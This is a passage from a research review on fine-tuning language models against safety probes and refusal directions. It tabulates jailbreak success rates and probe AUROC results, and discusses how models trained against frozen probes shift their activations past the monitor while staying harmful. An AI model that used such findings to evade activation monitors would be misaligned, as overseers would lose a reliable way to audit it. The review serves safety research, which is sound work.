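Conflicts between task and safety gradients seem common. *NeuronGuard* (2026) observed them in a large fraction of training steps. It picks one of the two gradients at random and corrects it, so that the same objective isn't always compromised. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, fine-tuned Llama-2 on harmless instructions and compared the direction that improves the task with the direction that makes harmful answers more likely. In many layers, the cosine between them was above 0.3, so removing the harmful component there would reduce immediate task progress by at least 9%.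 These safety gradients come from losses on safe and harmful answers, so they don't show how often a probe's gradient would conflict with the task.

Even knowing exactly how much the correction slows initial progress on the task would not predict the final accuracy. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both starting at 0, and raising x damages the probe but changing y does not. If the task loss is ½(x + y − 2)², the cosine between the task and probe gradients is −0.71, and the correction halves the initial progress. But the model can still learn the task perfectly by raising y to 2 and leaving x at 0.

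Suppose the task loss is 50(y − 0.1)² + 0.005(x − 100)². The cosine is −0.1, and the correction reduces initial progress by only 1%. But y soon reaches its best value, after which the model can improve only by raising x. The correction prevents this, so 99% of the original loss remains. How much the correction hurts in the end depends on whether the model can learn the task another way, and one has to train it to find out.

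### Holding one direction or the whole activation

Penalizing changes in the probe's score restricts the model far less than penalizing changes in the whole activation. Suppose that learning a task moves an activation with 4,096 entries by 5 units in a random direction. The movement along the probe's direction is typically about 5/√4096, or 0.08 units. A penalty on changes in the probe's score applies only to that part, whereas a penalty on |h′ − h|² applies to the entire movement.

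Fine-tuning doesn't move activations at random, but the movement can still have little overlap with the probe's direction. In Shire and Kim's LoRA runs, cancelling the benign activations' average movement along that direction would have removed less than 0.4% of the squared movement.

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tested a penalty of this kind during ordinary task training. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for benign instructions from the average for malicious ones. The result, r, is called the refusal direction because strengthening it makes a model refuse and removing it makes the model comply. While fine-tuning the model, they penalized the change in each activation's reading along r:

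L = L_task + α Σ |r·h′ − r·h|,

where the sum covers every layer and every token of the responses in the training data, and α plays the role of λ.

If a frozen probe uses r as its weights, r·h′ − r·h is exactly the change in its score, so a penalty of zero would mean the probe ranks and flags the penalized tokens as before. This would not necessarily hold for other text. Most of the training data was benign, so the scores of harmful prompts could still have changed.

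Du and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 general conversations. They then tested the models on 500 new reasoning problems and six sets of harmful requests, four of which used jailbreaks. They counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrase from a list of refusals.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Task accuracy (%) | Successful attacks (%) |
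|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | None | 41.6 | 6.1 |
| | Ordinary | 66.0 | 61.2 |
| | Light constraint | 66.2 | 28.8 |
| | Strong early constraint and safety examples | 67.0 | 12.9 |
| LLaMA3 8B | None | 73.6 | 5.7 |
| | Ordinary | 76.6 | 71.3 |
| | Light constraint | 76.4 | 62.7 |
| | Strong early constraint and safety examples | 76.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | None | 63.4 | 18.9 |
| | Ordinary | 75.0 | 69.1 |
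| | Light constraint | 74.8 | 36.3 |
| | Strong early constraint and safety examples | 76.0 | 17.6 |

The constraint did not detectably reduce accuracy. Every constrained model scored within one percentage point of the ordinary one, a difference of at most five problems. The standard error of each accuracy is about two points, so a small drop could have gone unnoticed. LLaMA2 is the most informative case because it gained 24 points from fine-tuning, while LLaMA3 gained only three, which left little gain for the constraint to reduce.

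Part of the safety improvement in the last row for each model comes from adding 1,000 safety examples. On LLaMA2, the examples alone lowered the attack rate to 35.3%, and using the constraint as well lowered it to 12.9%.

When this method applied the constraint for the whole run, a stronger constraint (α of 1 or 2 instead of 0.1 or 0.2) reduced the number of successful attacks, but the models also gained less on the task.

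Du and colleagues largely avoided this drawback by applying the strong constraint at the start and then training without it. They chose this schedule because the refusal direction moved most during the first epoch (one pass through the data). Shire and Kim's results fit this pattern, since their frozen probes had the largest errors after only 25 steps. The schedule required about four extra epochs for the two LLaMA models and about sixteen for Qwen2, or half as many with the safety examples.

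Du and colleagues also tested a broader constraint, SPPFT, which did worse in the same experiments. It finds the layers that matter most for safety and freezes their weights. On LLaMA2, it lowered task accuracy from 66.0% to 59.6%, and 47.4% of attacks still succeeded. When they trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, SPPFT scored 26.4%, compared with 32.2% for ordinary fine-tuning and 32.0% for their own method with safety examples. Freezing some layers doesn't hold every activation in place, because the activations entering those layers can still change. But the results are consistent with the idea that a narrow constraint makes it easier for the model to learn the task.

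These are the most direct results on whether protecting a direction reduces task accuracy, but they don't show whether a probe still works after training. Du and colleagues recomputed the refusal direction after training and found that their constraint kept it closer to the original. They did not report the AUROC of a frozen or refit probe. The angle can't replace that measurement, because in the distilled models a frozen probe could keep working even when the direction turned by 30 degrees or more.

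### Steering updates away from harmful changes

The method in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* also works during ordinary task training, but it doesn't hold a direction fixed. Its "probe" is a small vector added to the activations, not a classifier.

At every step, the method uses harmful requests, each paired with a safe and a harmful answer, to find a small weight change that would make harmful answers more likely. It then looks for a vector to add to the activations in layers 11 to 20 so that this change would raise the task loss. Finally, it computes the task gradient with the vector in place and updates the weights, which are now less likely to move in the harmful direction. Each step uses a new vector, so the finished model needs no extra component.

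Wu and colleagues compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning on five tasks, using Llama2-7B:

| Task | Accuracy before (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | With the method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 64.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
| WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles) | 49.4 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 28.6 | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| SST2 (sentiment) | 89.7 | 95.9 | 93.8 |
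| AG News (news topics) | 68.1 | 80.4 | 82.8 |
| Average | 60.1 | 69.3 | 70.1 |

Accuracy fell on two tasks and rose on three, so the method did not consistently reduce it. The average share of harmful answers was 24.9% with the method, compared with 31.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 30.9% before fine-tuning. Each training step takes longer because the method computes several gradients.

These results also show that the immediate slowdown from a gradient conflict is a poor guide to final task performance. The cosines above 0.3 suggested that avoiding harmful updates would slow learning considerably, but the finished models did their tasks about as well. The method doesn't remove the harmful component exactly, so this is not a clean test of the formula. Wu and colleagues also measured only harmful answers, so the results don't show whether a harmful-prompt classifier would still have worked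 after fine-tuning.

### Training a small model against toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, measured probes directly in Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. They had the model respond to toxic comments from online discussions and used a separate text classifier to label each response as toxic or not. They then trained linear probes to predict those labels from the activations at layer 20.

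They tried two ways of using the probes. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to predict 10,000 toxic comments, with a frozen probe's toxicity score added to the loss. This matches the joint objective with λ = 1 and no KL anchor, except that the probe term lowers the probe's score instead of preserving it. In preference training, the model wrote five responses to each comment, and the probe's scores identified the least and most toxic. The model then learned to make the least toxic response more likely relative to the most toxic one.

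Wehner and Fritz tested the probes used in training, held-out probes they had trained beforehand, and new probes trained on the finished model. In the table, perplexity measures how badly the model predicts toxic comments, so lower is better. Before training, perplexity was about 39, and 22% to 23% of the model's responses were toxic.

| Training | Signal | Toxic responses | Training probes, AUROC | Held-out probes, AUROC | New probes, AUROC | Perplexity |
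|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | No probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 33.28 |
| | One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 | 33.45 |
| | Ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 | 33.57 |
| Preference | Text classifier | 11% | | 0.866 | 0.770 | 41.78 |
| | One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 | 41.35 |
| | Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 41.42 |

The supervised runs come close to testing the full question, because the model had something new to learn. It learned to predict the comments almost as well with the penalty as without it, with the penalty raising perplexity by at most 0.9%. New probes could still detect toxicity, with an AUROC of at least 0.957. The frozen probes that training pushed against also ranked responses well, although their scores fell. The run without a penalty is a rare example of ordinary fine-tuning with both a task measure and a frozen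 probe's AUROC. In that run, held-out probes and new ones had almost the same AUROC (0.957 and 0.958), so drift barely worsened the ranking.

But the penalty barely changed the model's behavior. Wehner and Fritz found that 35 of 100 responses were toxic, instead of 38. In a separate comparison, they raised λ as high as 1,000, and the rate varied between 32% and 42% with no steady trend. The task was to imitate toxic comments, which encourages the model to represent toxicity, so a probe for a property unrelated to the task might not do as well.

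In the preference runs, new probes unexpectedly worked much better after training with probes (0.926 to 0.992) than after training with the text classifier (0.770). Wehner and Fritz suggest that preferring responses by their probe scores tends to preserve the features that the probe reads.

The labels are another possible explanation, which Wehner and Fritz did not test. In the baseline run, the same text classifier was used to select the preferred responses and to label which of the finished model's responses were toxic. Training may have eliminated the clearest cases and left borderline ones that would be hard for any probe to classify. Each result comes from a single training run, and Wehner and Fritz warn that their measurements are noisy.

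### Updating the probe during training

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests larger models and compares frozen probes with probes updated as the model changes. Its objective, L_probe + β·L_KL, has no task loss, so the models don't learn a new skill. The only possible gain is less harmful or more honest behavior.

In the harmfulness experiments, the model writes responses to harmful and benign prompts, and the probe scores every token. The loss for a token is max(0, 1 + z), which is zero once the probe's score z is −1 or lower. After each step, the researchers run 1,500 labelled responses through the changed model and continue training the probe on the new activations. Over 50 steps, that adds up to 75,000 responses, although training the probe takes little compute. Training a new probe from scratch after every step gave broadly similar results.

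The researchers started with two models that readily comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that they had modified to remove its tendency to refuse. The harmfulness scores below run from 0 to 1 and come from 40 harmful prompts held out from training. The AUROC is for a new linear probe on the finished model. For the last row of each model, the researchers combined 16 nonlinear probes and counted a token as harmful if any probe classified it as harmful.

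| Model | Probe during training | Harmfulness | New probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | No training | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| | Frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| | Updated | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| | 16 updated nonlinear probes | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | No training | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| | Frozen | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| | Updated | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| | 16 updated nonlinear probes | 0.05 | 0.87 |

When the probe was frozen, its loss fell to zero but the model stayed harmful, because the activations had shifted across the probe's boundary, as described earlier. Training with updated probes made the models much less harmful, and probes could still detect harmfulness almost as well as before.

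The method also made Qwen3-14B more honest. On 100 prompts that pressure a model to contradict what it says when not pressured, its share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one updated linear probe and to 70% with the 16 nonlinear ones. After training, new probes for dishonesty had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before.

### How strong is this result?

For each model, the researchers reported the least harmful or most honest version that kept at least 95% of the original utility. Their results therefore show that a model can combine better behavior, nearly all of its general ability and a readable property. These goals may still conflict. Further training might have improved behavior while lowering utility, and the researchers stopped harmfulness runs when utility fell below 80%.

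Averages can also hide losses in particular abilities. With updated probes, Llama's score for following instructions fell from 0.58 to 0.51, while its knowledge and arithmetic scores held steady or rose. The drop could be partly chance, since the test had only 100 prompts. Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose tendency to refuse was intact, scored about the same (0.52).

More seriously, many of the harmless responses were useless. The models almost never refused outright. Sometimes they reinterpreted the request. When asked how to make a bomb, for example, Llama gave a recipe for a "bomb" dish. But a large share of the responses, especially from Mistral, were broken text. In one example, a request for a plan to post fake reviews produced a long list of numbers with nothing beside them.

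The utility score doesn't reflect this damage because it measures performance on ordinary questions, not harmful requests. The damage doesn't seem to have made the models refuse harmless prompts, which they did at most 6% of the time on a separate test. Responses in the honesty experiments stayed coherent, so those experiments are better evidence that training against a probe can improve behavior without breaking the model.

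The main probe test used new examples from the same dataset as the probe's training data, which could hide a loss of generality. The researchers checked this with three other sets of prompts and responses for each model. Nearly all the scores were within 0.04 of their values before training. The largest fall, from 0.97 to 0.91, was for Mistral trained against the nonlinear probes. They reported the score from the best layer in each case, so a monitor fixed at one layer could do worse. In the runs with a new probe at every step, harmfulness became harder to detect in some later layers.

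Most of these tests also ran the probe on text that the trained model had not written. The main test used responses from an existing dataset, and another set used responses written by the original model. High scores show that the trained model still distinguishes harmful from benign text when it reads it. They are weaker evidence that a probe would detect harmful content in the model's own responses, which had changed considerably.

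The improvement in behavior was also fragile. The researchers gave four of the safer Llama models further LoRA training on 400 harmless conversations. The harmfulness score of the model trained with 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct hardly changed (0.11 to 0.12). The researchers did not retest the probes afterward. A developer who trains against a probe and then fine-tunes on a task could therefore lose the improvement, and may need to keep the probe loss in place during task training, though no experiment here tests that combination.

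When a probe is used as a monitor, this kind of training keeps the monitored information readable but does not preserve a frozen probe's alarms. Updating the probe requires labelled examples, just as refitting does.

### Should developers train on a model's internals?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected in 2025 to any use of interpretability tools as training signals, calling it "the most forbidden technique". He worries that a model may learn to evade the tools people use to audit it without behaving any better. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2026 that both the possible benefits and the risk to those tools deserve more empirical research. The frozen-probe runs on Mistral and Llama illustrate Mowshowitz's concern, because the loss reached zero while harmful responses continued. The runs with updated probes are evidence against a blanket ban, at least for small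 models and 30 to 50 training steps. But updating works only if the labels stay correct. People can check whether a text is harmful, but labeling deception that a model engages in on its own is much harder. The honesty experiments avoided this problem by training the probes on examples in which a model was instructed to lie. As a partial safeguard, Wehner and Fritz tested keeping some probes out of training and using them only for auditing. They concluded that this adds little when retraining is possible, so it is likely to matter most when new labels are scarce.
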